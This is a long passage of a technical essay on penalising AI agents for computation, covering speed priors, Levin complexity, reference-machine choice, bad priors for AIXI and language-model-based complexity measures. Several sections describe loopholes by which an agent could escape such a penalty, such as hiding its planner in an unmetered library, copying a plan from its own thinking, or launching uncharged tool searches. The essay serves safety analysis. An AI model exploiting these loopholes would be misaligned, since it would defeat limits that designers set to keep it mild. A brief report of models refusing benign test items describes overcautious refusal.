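Under the length and algorithmic priors, the chance of another drop depends mainly on how long ago the last one was. It roughly halves with every unit of waiting, where unit k is the longest time that any halting program of k bits can run. This time is given by the busy beaver function, which grows faster than any computable function.

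The algorithmic prior is more optimistic than the length prior. If the best description so far is 100 bits longer than the point the search has reached on the scale, the algorithmic prior makes another drop about 99 times as likely as the length prior does, and the expected progress about 2,500 times as large. Under the speed prior, the chance of another drop is approximately zero, which is why Herrmann and Schmidhuber call it the most "conservative" of the three.

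They warn that this is partly an artifact of busy beaver times, because even a logarithmic penalty on such a time is enormous. They therefore also ran every program up to a certain length in three simple but universal systems, including about 2.3 billion programs in the minimal language Brainfuck, with a limit of 100,000 steps. The logarithm of that limit is only about 17 bits, and the speed prior was noticeably less pessimistic there. In the cellular automaton Rule 110, where no program finishes very quickly, it differed even less from the algorithmic prior.

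An agent that studies its data only while it expects progress would presumably stop earlier under a speed prior, because it would expect to find nothing. If it could see that searching through more plans would help, the prior wouldn't stop it from doing so.

### Cheap worlds and expensive searches

A speed prior over explanations of data is therefore a different thing from an effort penalty, even when both use the same sum. Suppose an agent considers several possible environments e, each a program that takes t steps to produce what the agent would observe. With S_Kt as its prior, and before it has observed anything, the agent chooses the plan that maximizes

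Σ 2^(−|e|)/t · U(plan, e)

The length and time in this formula are those of the environment's program, so the formula gives the same value whether the agent compared ten plans or all of them. An effort penalty would instead penalize the agent's own computation.

AIXI, a theoretical agent due to Hutter, predicts its environment with Solomonoff's prior and chooses actions by considering every possible sequence of actions and observations up to some horizon. *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (2020) describes a version that uses the speed prior instead. This version still has to consider every sequence, and there are 10²⁰ of them with 10 possible actions, 10 possible observations and a horizon of 10 steps.

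The agent expects a world that takes little computation, but its own running time includes an exponentially growing factor for computing the speed prior.

A speed prior can also give an agent wrong beliefs without making it milder. Suppose an agent plays chess against Shannon's exhaustive search machine. The opponent's program is short, but its 10¹²⁰ or so steps per move reduce its weight by about 400 bits compared with its weight under M. If the agent's other hypothesis is that the opponent picks at random from 30 legal moves, each move the search program predicts correctly adds about 5 bits of evidence for that program, so the agent needs about 80 such moves to offset the penalty. Until then it underestimates its opponent, but it can still search as deeply as it likes for its own moves.

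Some AI safety researchers use "speed prior" to mean a preference for fast programs among the models that training might produce, which *getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* considers as a possible way to select against deception. This preference applies to the agent's own program, so it is closer to a penalty on the agent than to a belief about the world.

Hutter's time-bounded version of AIXI also places its limits on the agent's side. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* outlines an agent that runs every program up to a given length, stops each one at a time limit, and picks the best output. These limits apply to each program separately, not to the whole search, so with programs of up to 100 bits and a million steps each, the agent may use about 10³⁶ steps to choose a single action.

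## How the choice of reference machine changes the bill

Every penalty so far counts bits and steps on a reference machine, which somebody has to choose. That choice can matter even though any two universal machines give every string the same Kolmogorov complexity up to a fixed number of bits, because in a penalty that fixed number can be larger than everything the agent stands to gain.

### The invariance theorem

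Let V and W be two universal machines with self-delimiting programs. An interpreter for W on V is a program that makes V treat whatever comes next as W would. If the shortest such interpreter has a bits, then for every string x

K_V(x) ≤ K_W(x) + a

The proof takes three steps:

1. Take the shortest program for x on W, which has K_W(x) bits.
2. Put the interpreter in front of it. V reads the interpreter, handles the rest as W would, and prints x.
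3. The combined program has K_W(x) + a bits, and the shortest program for x on V can't be longer than that.

The same argument in the other direction gives K_W(x) ≤ K_V(x) + b, where b is the length of an interpreter for V on W. The two complexities therefore never differ by more than the larger of a and b, neither of which depends on x. Hutter credits the theorem to Solomonoff, Kolmogorov and Chaitin, and adds that many regard it as the birth of the field.

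These constants can be small. John Tromp's *Binary Lambda Calculus* describes a minimal programming language he designed and gives an 829-bit interpreter in it for Brainfuck. Herrmann and Schmidhuber use Brainfuck in some of their experiments. Any Brainfuck program therefore has an equivalent in Tromp's language that is only about 840 bits longer, including a closing bracket. Tromp leaves writing an interpreter for his language in Brainfuck as an exercise.

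The theorem needs a machine that can run another machine's programs unchanged after a fixed prefix. *Notes on random reals* (2012) points out that a machine can be universal in Turing's original sense without meeting this condition. Suppose a machine requires every bit of a program twice, so that 101 becomes 110011. It can still compute anything computable, but a 1,000-bit program now takes 2,000 bits, and no constant bounds the difference for all programs. If the charge covers length alone, halving λ corrects this. If it also includes the logarithm of running time, the doubling gives length twice as much weight relative to that logarithm, much as Schmidhuber's speed prior does.

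### The interpreter also takes time

For Kt, the slowdown matters too. Suppose V needs at most s steps to imitate one step of W. A program of length l that takes t steps on W becomes a program of length l + a that takes at most st steps on V, so

Kt_V(x) ≤ Kt_W(x) + a + log₂ s

A 1,000-bit interpreter that runs 1,000 times slower than the original therefore raises Kt by at most about 1,010 bits.

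This is a constant only if s doesn't depend on the running time. A Turing machine with one tape needs about n² steps to check whether an n-bit string reads the same backwards, because its head has to travel back and forth, while a machine with two tapes needs only a few times n. When imitation turns t steps into t², the extra term is log₂ t, which is about 30 bits for a billion steps and 60 bits for 10¹⁸. Doubling t then adds two bits to the charge instead of one.

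Levin avoided this by using Kolmogorov–Uspensky machines, which keep their data in a network of linked cells instead of on a tape. A universal machine of this type can imitate any other with only a constant-factor slowdown.

### Why a constant is too much for a penalty

Changing the reference machine changes a string's complexity by at most a constant, which rarely matters in asymptotic theory because the strings can grow. If each machine can run the other's programs through a 1,000-bit interpreter, the two complexities of a typical billion-bit string differ by at most about one part in a million. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, note that changing the machine behind Solomonoff's prior also changes the number of prediction errors on a computable sequence only by a constant, however long the sequence gets.

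A penalty applies to one decision, and the programs it applies to have a fixed size. In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, Müller writes that the constants that depend on the choice of reference machine are a nuisance in artificial intelligence, among other fields, because it often deals with short strings.

The agent responds to the difference between two programs' charges, which is even less stable than either charge alone. Changing machines can raise one charge by up to a bits and lower the other by up to b. The theorem therefore guarantees that two programs keep their order only if their lengths differ by more than a + b, which is 2,000 bits here. If utility lies between 0 and 1 and λ is 0.008 per bit, the charge for 125 bits already cancels the best possible outcome.

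### One planner built in

Suppose designers have to choose between two agent programs. One is cautious, and its shortest version on machine V has 100 bits. The other is a planner that searches for the best plan it can find, and it has 110 bits. (Real agents are far longer, but the argument depends only on the difference.)

Machine W is a copy of V with two changes. The code 00000 runs the planner, and every program written for V needs the prefix 111. The cautious program now has 103 bits and the planner has 5. With λ = 0.008, U − λC comes out as follows:

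| Program | Expected utility | Length on V | Score on V | Length on W | Score on W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 0.90 | 100 bits | 0.10 | 103 bits | 0.076 |
| Planner | 0.95 | 110 bits | 0.07 | 5 bits | 0.91 |

On V, the penalty works as intended. The planner's extra 0.05 of utility is less than the 0.08 penalty for its ten extra bits, so the cautious program scores higher. On W, the planner has both the higher utility and the smaller penalty, so it scores higher at every positive λ, and raising λ only widens the gap.

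This is consistent with the invariance theorem. W can run any program for V if three extra bits precede it. In the other direction, an interpreter for W on V needs at least 105 bits, since a shorter one would give the planner a program of fewer than 110 bits on V. The theorem's constant is therefore about as large as the planner.

Ordinary programming languages have unintended biases of this kind. In Python, `max(plans, key=score)` runs an exhaustive search in 21 characters, while a quantilizer's random pick takes nearly 60 with the standard library. In a language with a keyword for the random pick, the random pick would be shorter than the search. A language model used as the reference machine would have far more built in than a keyword like that.

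### A machine made for one agent

Müller gives an extreme example. He starts with a natural universal machine and a string of a million random bits, which almost certainly has no program much shorter than itself. He then defines a second machine that prints the whole string when given the one-bit program 0. When given a 1 followed by any program for the first machine, it runs that program as before. The string's algorithmic probability rises from about 2^(−1,000,000) to more than 1/2, while each of the first machine's programs gets only one bit longer.

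The string could also be an agent's code. A ten-million-bit maximizer would then have a program length of one bit, and every rival's program would become one bit longer. Müller points out that nothing in the theory marks his machine as a worse choice than the natural one, although it looks contrived.

A designer therefore has to choose the reference machine before the agent exists and keep it fixed. If the agent can add routines to the software library its programs run on, and the library's length isn't counted, the agent can delegate its planning by storing its planner in the library and calling it with a short instruction.

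A designer could also choose a reference machine with a mild program built in, so that this program has the lowest penalty of any agent. But this requires knowing which program is mild, and a designer who knows that can install the program directly.

### What a hostile machine does to AIXI

Leike and Hutter studied how a bad choice of reference machine affects AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, whose initial beliefs depend on that machine. Assuming rewards between 0 and 1, they construct two machines that ruin its behaviour.

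Their "indifference prior" makes AIXI's actions irrelevant. Suppose the agent lives for m steps and has two possible actions at each step. Every program on this prior's reference machine starts with m arbitrary bits, one for each step, and the machine swaps the agent's action for the other one whenever that step's bit is 1. All strings of m bits have the same weight, so the agent expects each action to be swapped with probability one half, whatever happened at earlier steps. Its choices therefore don't affect its expected reward, and every policy is optimal.

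The "dogmatic prior" ties AIXI to any computable policy its creator likes:

1. Take an environment that behaves exactly as AIXI would ordinarily expect while the agent follows the policy, and gives zero reward forever after the first deviation.
2. Give this environment 1,000 times the weight of AIXI's ordinary beliefs.
3. While the agent follows the policy, both hypotheses predict the same observations, so no evidence ever changes the ratio of 1,000 to 1.
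4. Deviating is then worth at most 1/1,001, because the agent almost certainly expects punishment. AIXI follows the policy as long as it ordinarily expects more than 0.001 from it.

The bad machine needs only about 10 extra bits to run an ordinary machine's programs. If the policy predicts every third bit of a sequence correctly and gets the rest wrong, AIXI follows it and does worse than random guessing. Leike and Hutter also show that AIXI on a bad machine can score arbitrarily close to the minimum on Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence, which is based on the same kind of prior. They conclude that no invariance theorem can exist for AIXI. Evidence corrects a predictor's bad prior because the predictor sees the next bit whatever it guessed, but an agent's bad prior can persist because the agent never sees the results of actions it didn't take.

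*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) extends the dogmatic prior to classes of environments that don't contain the agent's own mixture of beliefs. It gives each environment a twin that punishes deviation and has much more weight. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) still lists bad priors as a limitation of AIXI, and says extra exploration alleviates it. One way to explore more is Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks an environment at random according to its current beliefs and acts for a while as if it were the true one.

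These results concern AIXI's beliefs about the world, and AIXI isn't penalized for its own computation, so they don't show that a bad reference machine makes an effort penalty dangerous. A dogmatic prior could even make AIXI mild by leading it to do nothing at all. The results also show only that bad reference machines exist, not that a designer would pick one by accident.

For penalties, the example with 103 and 5 bits is better evidence, and in one way the problem is worse than AIXI's. Exploration can correct a false belief, but the planner's 5-bit penalty stays the same whatever the agent observes.

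### Choosing a very small machine

One reply is to pick a machine so small that nothing can hide in it. Tromp's binary lambda calculus is a good candidate. It builds programs from functions alone, with three rules for writing them in bits: 00 starts a function, 01 applies one function to another, and a run of 1s followed by a 0 refers to a variable. Tromp gives actual programs, and therefore actual constants:

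| Program in Tromp's language | Size |
|---|---|
| Universal machine | 232 bits |
| Universal machine that reads bytes | 355 bits |
| Brainfuck interpreter | 829 bits |
| Sequence that marks the prime numbers | 167 bits |
| String of 65,536 ones | 55 bits |

For comparison, the file compressor gzip needs 344 bits for the same string of ones.

The 232-bit size of Tromp's interpreter depends on the language it is written in, so it is not an objective sign of simplicity. The same machine takes 650 bytes, or 5,200 bits, in C, according to the International Obfuscated C Code Contest (IOCCC), which published it. A machine's size in its own language is a particularly poor test of simplicity. Müller counts the bits one machine needs to emulate another, and by that count every machine needs zero bits to emulate itself, including the one he built around a random string.

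Leike and Hutter consider a stricter rule that requires short interpreters in both directions between the chosen machine and some reference machine. They object that this "just pushes the choice of the UTM [universal Turing machine] to the reference machine".

Such a rule still helps against large hidden programs, since nobody can hide a ten-million-bit agent in a 650-byte interpreter. But it wouldn't stop someone from hiding the 110-bit planner, which would take up 14 bytes, or a general search loop, which isn't much larger.

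There are also several small machines to choose from. *Binary Lambda Calculus and Combinatory Logic* (Tromp, 2006) gives compact interpreters for two languages, and the theory gives no reason to prefer either. If an interpreter for each language took 200 bits to write in the other, two programs would be certain to keep the same order by length in both languages only if their lengths differed by more than 400 bits.

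For large programs, a disagreement of a few hundred bits between small reference machines may be acceptable. If one agent's program is 10 million bits long and another's is 11 million, a difference that small can't reverse their order. It also has a negligible effect on the bill if λ, the price per bit, is set low enough for programs of that length. The choice among small machines is therefore a serious problem only when the programs are close in length.

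Running time needs a separate convention for what counts as a step. In the lambda calculus, a natural step is to substitute an argument into a function, but one substitution can copy an argument of any size. The number of substitutions can therefore differ from the number of symbols copied by much more than a constant factor.

### Looking for a canonical machine

Müller tried to determine which machines are natural by how easily other machines can emulate them. His idea was that contrived machines are hard to emulate. For example, the machine with the built-in random string can emulate the natural one after reading a single bit, but the natural one must read the string's million bits before it can emulate the contrived one.

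He turned this into a random walk that starts at some universal machine. Feeding that machine a random bit makes it behave like some other machine, and the walk moves there and repeats, skipping any bit that would lead to a machine that isn't universal. If each machine had a stable long-run share of the visits, those shares would be natural weights, and using them to average over all machines would give a complexity that doesn't depend on which machine is chosen.

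No such stable shares exist. Müller proves this with an infinite chain of universal machines. After i random bits, the i-th machine turns into the next one in the chain, unless all i bits are 0. The probability that the walk stays on the chain forever is at least

(1 − 1/2)(1 − 1/4)(1 − 1/8) … ≈ 0.289

so the walk has a good chance of never coming back to where it started. Müller compares the chain to a computer virus, because each machine mostly emulates a slightly modified copy of itself.

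Some restricted sets of machines do have stable shares, but somebody has to choose the set. If one set works, systematically renaming all its outputs gives another that works equally well. Müller argues that every attempt to remove the constants will fail because of this ambiguity. In his example, one can describe a box of gas by listing the particles' positions before or after their velocities, and the two descriptions can differ in complexity. His theorems cover only his own construction, so he hasn't proved the general claim, but I find his argument for it convincing.

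An agent's plans have the same ambiguity. A delivery robot's plan can list streets before times or times before streets. The robot's control software determines the format, but its engineers probably chose that format for convenience.

### Charging only for differences

The last reply is that the machine can be arbitrary because only differences in charge affect the agent's choice. If changing the machine added the same number of bits to every program, the change would cancel out. But the invariance theorem only limits how large the shift can be, and the shift can vary from program to program. In the example, the cautious program was 10 bits shorter than the planner on V but 98 bits longer on W.

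The reply works much better for two runs of the same program, because the program's length cancels out on any machine. If one machine is 1,000 times slower than another on every instruction, it adds about 10 bits to the Levin cost of each run, and these bits also cancel out.

Changing machines doesn't slow every program by the same factor, but taking the logarithm makes the differences small. The two route-planning methods compared earlier differed by a factor of about 33,000 in vertices and 20,000 in time. The base-2 logarithms of these ratios are 15.0 and 14.3 bits, so switching from vertices to seconds changes the difference in charge by less than one bit.

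That holds only if no single instruction does a large amount of work. Suppose a machine has a planning instruction that does a trillion steps of search but counts as one step. Using it once adds nothing to the logarithmic time term in Kt, while running the same search in ordinary instructions would add about 40 bits. The invariance theorem for Kt still holds, because a trillion is a constant slowdown factor. If the time term grew linearly with the number of steps, the instruction would reduce it from a trillion units to one.

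## Language models as the reference machine

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 use a fixed language model as the reference machine. They measure the length of a text by how improbable it is under the model, and running time by the number of thinking tokens (words or parts of words) the model generates before its answer. A language model is a very large reference machine. One with 14 billion weights, stored at four bits each, takes up 56 billion bits, compared with 232 bits for Tromp's universal machine. The advantage is that anyone with a copy of the model can measure both length and running time.

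### Probability as program length

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability P(x) of a text x is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and −log₂ P(x) is the text's length in bits. A text of three tokens with probabilities 1/2, 1/8 and 1/4 has probability 1/64 and a length of 6 bits.

This is a real code length, as *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* explains. Arithmetic coding, a compression method, can use the model's probabilities to encode the text in about that many bits, and the same model can be used to decode them. The length is therefore an upper bound on Kolmogorov complexity, up to a constant, if the reference machine already contains the model. On a machine without it, the program would also have to include the weights. *Dialectics* treats the model, the rules for splitting text into tokens, and the formatting as parts of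 a public protocol. Changing any of them can change the length, but everyone who follows the same protocol gets the same result.

Rafael Pass makes the comparison with programs exact in *The Value of a Prompt* (August 2026, revised October). A model chooses its tokens at random, so one random number between 0 and 1 can determine its whole output. Each possible output corresponds to an interval of these numbers whose width is the output's probability. A program is a string of bits that specifies the random number precisely enough to leave only one possible output.

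Suppose an output has probability 0.3 and its interval runs from 0.3 to 0.6. The shortest bit string that keeps the number inside this interval is 011, which restricts it to between 0.375 and 0.5. The output's LLM-relative Kolmogorov complexity is therefore 3 bits, while −log₂ 0.3 is about 1.7. Pass proves that the two quantities always differ by less than 2 bits, so he uses −log₂ of the probability, which is simpler.

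In *Artificiality's First Exam* (Hernández-Orallo, 2026), the program is instead a description in ordinary language, which the model carries out. For example, "the kings and queens of England" is a program for a long list of names. Its length is measured by how improbable those six words are, while Pass's measure would use the improbability of the list itself. Counting tokens would be misleading because, with a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, each one would count as 17 bits, however predictable it was.

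Finding the shortest description of this kind is intractable in general, so Hernández-Orallo uses the best one that another language model can find. His values are therefore upper bounds. Pass avoids the problem because his measure doesn't require a search over descriptions.

### Adding the thinking

A reasoning model can make an improbable answer probable by thinking first. Suppose a model receives a question y and generates a stretch of thinking H. We could interrupt it after t tokens and make it answer. Let G(t) be the probability that it then gives exactly the answer z, and let κ(t) be the cost of getting that far, in units of one token. Pass defines the realized-thought Levin complexity of z as

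min over t of { −log₂ G(t) + log₂ κ(t) }

The first term takes the place of program length and the second is the logarithm of running time, as in Levin's Kt.

Pass's main choice of κ counts 1 unit for each token the model reads and 32 for each token it generates, because a computer can read many tokens in parallel but has to generate them one at a time. Take a made-up question of 128 tokens, with an answer of three tokens including the end marker. One more token marks the end of the thinking, so κ(t) = 128 + 32(t + 4). One run might look like this:

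| Thinking tokens before the answer | Probability of z | −log₂ G | Cost κ | log₂ κ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/4,096 | 12 bits | 256 | 8 bits | 20 bits |
| 248 | 1/64 | 6 bits | 8,192 | 13 bits | 19 bits |
| 1,016 | 1/2 | 1 bit | 32,768 | 15 bits | 16 bits |
| 2,040 | 0.99 | 0.01 bits | 65,536 | 16 bits | 16.01 bits |

If these are the only stopping points, the complexity is 16 bits. The last thousand tokens nearly double the probability of the answer, but they double the running time.

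Another run would produce different thinking and a different total. Pass takes the median total over runs and calls it pKt, for probabilistic Levin–Kolmogorov complexity. The value of a prompt is the answer's pKt without the prompt minus its pKt with the prompt. If a hint lowers the median from 16 bits to 13, its value is 3 bits.

He prefers the median to an average because rare successes can dominate an average. Suppose the answer typically has a probability of 2^(−60) after thinking, but in one run in a billion the model finds the decisive idea and is then certain to give the answer. The average probability is about one in a billion, or 2^(−30), almost entirely because of that rare run, while the median is still 2^(−60).

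### Why it can be estimated

We can measure the probability of an answer by feeding it to the model token by token and multiplying the probabilities it assigns to the tokens. This works even for answers too unlikely to wait for, such as one with a probability of 2^(−60), which would turn up about once in 10¹⁸ attempts.

To estimate pKt, Pass therefore does the following:

1. Let the model think freely, and save the thinking.
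2. Cut the thinking off after every possible number of tokens, and calculate the probability of the answer each time.
3. Add the logarithm of the cost, and keep the lowest total for that run.
4. Repeat for k independent runs and take the median of the lowest totals.

A run of 2,000 tokens has only 2,001 stopping points, whereas classical Kt requires a minimum over all programs. The number of runs needed doesn't depend on how improbable the answer is. Pass's bound implies that 64 runs put the estimate between the 30th and 70th percentiles of the true distribution with at least 98.8% probability. Getting between the 45th and 55th percentiles with 99% probability takes about 1,060 runs.

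The estimate is easy to make because it measures something narrower than Kt. It measures how hard the text is for this model to produce, and gives little indication of whether a very different program could produce it easily. For example, a model that hasn't memorized or calculated the digits of π finds no more pattern in them than a file compressor does.

The number also has a concrete meaning in tokens. Fix one stretch of thinking and let the model try to answer from there, again and again, until it gives z. With a success probability of G(t), it needs 1/G(t) attempts on average. Each attempt costs κ(t), so the expected total is

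κ(t)/G(t)

At the best stopping point in the example, this is 32,768 divided by 1/2, or 65,536 units, which is 2¹⁶. The same holds for every run, so 2 to the power of pKt is the median of these expected amounts of computation. With a hint worth 3 bits, reproducing the answer typically takes one eighth of the computation.

### A hint on twelve word problems

Pass tried his measure on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems with worked solutions. He drew 100 problems at random, kept the first twelve whose solutions had at least three steps, and used the first step of each solution as the hint. In one problem, 300 birds visit a lake on the first day, the number doubles on the second, and it falls by 200 on the third. The hint gives the second day's count, 600, and the answer is the three-day total, 1,300.

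The model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, is small, with 1.5 billion weights. It answered each problem 64 times with the hint and 64 times without, for 1,536 runs in all. Pass inserted the hint at the start of the model's thinking because, in a preliminary comparison, putting it in the question had much less effect. He compared the two conditions at the 20th, 50th and 80th percentiles of cost.

The hint had positive value at all three percentiles for six of the twelve problems. For the other six, its effect was harmful, negligible or mixed, even though the hinted step was always correct.

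In five of the six problems where the hint clearly helped, it lowered the probability of the right answer when the model had to answer immediately. The hint would therefore look harmful under a measure that ignored thinking. It helped because the model needed less thinking to reach the answer.

Pass also repeated the analysis with thinking counted at the reading rate, as if the thinking were already available. For several problems the hint then had almost no value, which suggests that it had mainly saved the model work it could have done itself. For others the hint still gave a substantial advantage, so it may also have steered the model towards the answer.

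As Pass says, the experiment illustrates the measure and does not evaluate hints in general. It covers one small model and twelve problems, and the five reversals come from a group he selected because the hint had helped.

### Padding with random text

The measure depends on what counts as the answer, and Pass warns that random text can inflate it. Suppose a model proves a theorem without help. Someone then defines the answer as the proof followed by 100 random tokens, and supplies those tokens in a prompt. With a vocabulary of 100,000, each random token adds about 16.6 bits to the difficulty of reproducing the answer without the prompt. The measure therefore credits the prompt with about 1,660 bits, although it contributed nothing to the proof.

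Where an automatic checker exists, his remedy is to use its verdict as the answer. The model's thinking has to contain a valid proof, and the answer is then "accepted", so it can't be padded. This also simplifies the measure, because the probability of "accepted" is 0 before a valid proof appears and 1 afterwards. The complexity of a run is therefore the logarithm of the computation used to reach the first valid proof.

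When there is no checker, he suggests having another model reword the answer while keeping its meaning, which he hopes would remove meaningless padding. He hasn't tested this. He also warns against treating a high pKt as a sign of a valuable answer, since a random string is also hard to produce.

### Information as speed

Achille and Soatto start from search rather than description, and arrive at nearly the same quantity. They define the proper time of a chain of thought h as

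T(h)/P(h)

where T(h) is its length in steps and P(h) is the probability that the model generates it. Its logarithm is log₂ T(h) − log₂ P(h), which is a Levin cost with improbability in place of program length.

Proper time is running time divided by the probability of success, because guessing would otherwise make a search look shorter than it is. For example, finding a particular 30-bit string by trying every possibility takes about 2³⁰ steps. A program that guesses the first 10 bits and searches for the rest takes only about 2²⁰ steps, but it succeeds once in 2¹⁰ attempts on average, so its proper time is still about 2²⁰ × 2¹⁰ = 2³⁰.

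Their main theorem says how much training can speed up this search:

log₂ (speed-up) = information that the training data share with the solution

The shared information is the number of bits by which training shortens the solution's description. It equals log₂ of the solution's probability after training minus log₂ of its probability before. If training raises the probability of a chain of thought from 2^(−60) to 2^(−40), the training data share 20 bits with it, and the search finds it about a million times faster.

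With these definitions, T(h) is the same before and after training, so it cancels and the proof takes one line. For the same reason, the theorem covers the speed-up from making the same chain of thought more probable but not the speed-up from learning a shorter one.

A second theorem limits the speed-up by the complexity of the process that generates the tasks. If past and future tasks are independent draws from one process q, past tasks can help only by providing information about q, so the logarithm of the speed-up is at most K(q). Achille and Soatto conclude that learning helps most in a complex world, contrary to the usual view that simplicity makes learning easier. But a process with a 1,000-bit description already allows a speed-up of 2¹⁰⁰⁰, so in practice the limit matters only for very simple processes.

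The paper assumes that human writing has no such limit. Under Hilberg's law, an empirical regularity, the information shared by two neighbouring stretches of n tokens grows as a power of n, with an exponent of about 0.8 for natural language. From this, the paper derives a power law for how the speed-up grows with training data.

Many tasks have more than one acceptable solution. For these, Achille and Soatto use the search cost

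min over t of t/F(t)

where F(t) is the probability that the model reaches a verified answer within t steps. If every attempt stops after t steps and a new one begins, it takes 1/F(t) attempts on average, so t/F(t) bounds the expected total. Suppose the model succeeds within 1,000 steps 1% of the time, within 10,000 steps 20% of the time, and within 100,000 steps 50% of the time. The three costs are 100,000, 50,000 and 200,000 steps, so restarting after 10,000 is best. The solver doesn't need to know this in advance. A standard schedule of restarts comes within a logarithmic factor of the best one.

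If every attempt is allowed to run to the end, any chance that the model never stops makes the expected running time infinite.

The search cost is closely related to pKt when a checker supplies the verdict. Pass shows that replacing the median with any other percentile, adding a penalty for how rare such fast runs are, and minimizing over percentiles gives the logarithm of the search cost. In the example, the fastest 20% of runs need at most 10,000 steps, and dividing by 0.2 gives 50,000 again. He still prefers the median because the minimum may depend on very rare runs, and estimating it could then take exponentially many samples.

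Achille and Soatto prove their results for tasks with a checker or a known reward, and they acknowledge that most real problems also involve uncertainty about what counts as success. An agent whose objective poorly represents what its designers want faces that uncertainty.

### A test with difficulty in bits

The best evidence that such a number tracks difficulty comes from the C-test, which Hernández-Orallo and Neus Minaya-Collado published in 1998. Test-takers continue letter sequences whose difficulty is measured by Levin's Kt on a very simple machine. Hernández-Orallo's 2026 version uses Qwen3-14B, a reasoning model with 14 billion weights, as the machine, so the sequences can draw on general knowledge. One lists the first letters of the chemical symbols in order of atomic number, beginning H, H, L, B, B, C, N, O, F, N.

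An item's difficulty is the Kt of its continuation given the visible terms. This is the smallest possible sum of two quantities: the length of a hint that makes the reference machine continue the sequence correctly, and the logarithm of the total number of tokens the machine then generates. For the sequence above, the hint might be "chemical elements". If the machine can continue correctly without a hint, the length is zero and only the running time counts.

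A sequence also needs a single defensible continuation. The letters a, b, b, c, c could follow the rule "the nth letter n times", which makes the next letter c, or "one a, then each letter twice", which makes it d. Such an item is questionable unless it includes enough terms to rule out every rival rule of similar length.

Hernández-Orallo used a second model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, to write the items and check them:

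1. It invented 151 rules in plain English, on themes such as chess openings.
2. It carried out each rule several times. For 107 rules the results were consistent.
3. It proposed shorter versions of each rule and looked for rivals, showing more terms where necessary. This left 71 unquestionable items.
4. Qwen3-14B had to produce the continuation from some hint, which it did for 51 items.

Twelve language models, from small open models to GPT-5.6 Sol, then tried each item three times. An attempt counted as correct only if all of the next five terms were right. The rank correlation between Kt and performance was −0.79, where −1 would mean that performance always fell as Kt rose. Each model's ability was defined as the difficulty at which it succeeds half the time. For the ten models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, ability had a correlation of 0.76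 with that score.

Running time contributed very little to this correlation. The length of the hint alone gave a correlation of −0.78. A few thousand tokens of thinking add about 12 bits, while the hardest item came to 380 bits, so the time term could hardly affect the order except among the easiest items. Even the number of characters in the original rule gave −0.68. In the hardest test, which covered items above 101 bits and the six strongest models, Kt had a correlation of −0.48 with accuracy, compared with −0.31 for the rule's length in characters.

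Refusals and unfinished replies complicate the scores. Some of Anthropic's models refused many items, perhaps because cryptic sequences resemble attempts to bypass their safety filters. Hernández-Orallo therefore used versions that pass refused requests to another model, which supplied roughly two fifths of the replies credited to Claude Fable 5.1. He counted the remaining refusals and unfinished replies as failures. Excluding those Anthropic models' missing answers did not change the correlation of −0.79.

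The test also covers only sequences, is in English, and is biased towards Western culture. It has only ten items at the top of the scale, above 190 bits, the point where the fitted success rate of GPT-5.6 Sol drops below a third.

Hernández-Orallo repeated the certification with two other reference machines, which shows how much the choice matters:

| Reference machine | Certified items | Hardest certified item | Where GPT-5.6 Sol falls to one third |
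|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 32 | 190 bits | 283 bits |
| Phi-4-reasoning (14 billion weights) | 38 | 187 bits | 178 bits |
| Qwen3-14B | 51 | 380 bits | 190 bits |

The 283-bit figure is an extrapolation, since Qwen3-8B had no certified items that hard. The certified items also differ between machines, so the rows aren't strictly comparable. But the smaller Qwen model often needed a longer hint for the same item, and its Kt was a much weaker predictor of GPT-5.6 Sol's successes, with a correlation of −0.27 instead of −0.65. Using a language model as the reference machine is still a convention, and two reasonable choices can differ by far more than the constants between small universal machines.

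### Charging an agent the same number

Pass measures the value of prompts and Hernández-Orallo grades tests, so neither penalizes an agent for its computation. Achille and Soatto do propose this, through the logarithmic and per-token penalties on time mentioned earlier. They want a solver to learn from its training data and to stop when further search is no longer worthwhile, but they don't aim to make it milder. Pass's approach in *The Value of a Prompt* follows his earlier work with Joseph Halpern, in which a utility function scores both an action and the computation behind it, much as U − λC does. Replacing C with pKt would cause problems that don't arise when pKt is used to measure the value of a prompt.

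Pass's measure uses the lowest-cost stopping point, which may come long before the agent stops. If the model in the worked example keeps checking its answer until it has generated 65,528 thinking tokens, the cost rises to 2²¹ units, but the complexity stays at 16 bits because the minimum is still at 1,016 tokens. An agent that kept checking whether the car was pink would therefore not be charged for the extra checks. To include them, a charge would have to use the point where the agent actually stopped, which gives 21 bits. It would also have to apply to that particular run, since the median is the same for a run with little search and one with a lot.

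The agent could avoid most of the description term too. Suppose a plan has 500 tokens and each adds one bit on average, so outputting it without thinking first adds 500 bits. If the agent first writes the plan in its thinking and then copies it, each token of the copy is almost certain, and the description length drops to nearly zero. Generating the plan twice doubles the running time, which adds only one bit. The remaining penalty is essentially the logarithm of the number of tokens, and a logarithmic penalty can leave an agent with no reason to stop searching.

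Designers could close this loophole by scoring the plan without showing the reference model the agent's thinking. The reference model would have to be a frozen copy, since otherwise training could lower the penalty just by making the plans the agent tends to choose more probable under the reference model. The average description length would then equal the KL divergence from the frozen copy plus the entropy of the agent's choices, which measures how random they are. Penalizing this length would be close to the KL penalty developers already use, with an extra penalty for randomness. For a quantilizer picking evenly among 1,024 plans, the random choice would add 10 bits to the penalty, even though that randomness is meant to make the quantilizer mild.

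A solution's Levin cost does not include what the reference model learned in training. By Achille and Soatto's theorem, each bit of information that the training data share with a solution halves the time needed to find it, and so lowers its Levin cost by one bit. If the model has learned to plan well, its plans have a low Levin cost for the same reason that the planner built into a reference machine did.

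The number of thinking tokens is at least a measure of computation that is hard to dispute. The count has to include every token, whatever its content, because a model can sometimes reach the right answer while generating only dots, as Achille and Soatto point out. But a token from a large model takes more computation than one from a small model, and a call to an outside tool may take only a few dozen tokens. Pass specifies that κ should include a price for such calls. If the designers leave it out, an agent can start a search of a trillion steps and be charged only for the tokens in the request.

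## Putting the charge into an agent's objective

Subtracting a penalty for computation from utility is an idea from economics that is older than AI safety. Economists use it to help explain why people don't bother with hard calculations.

### The price of testing a prime

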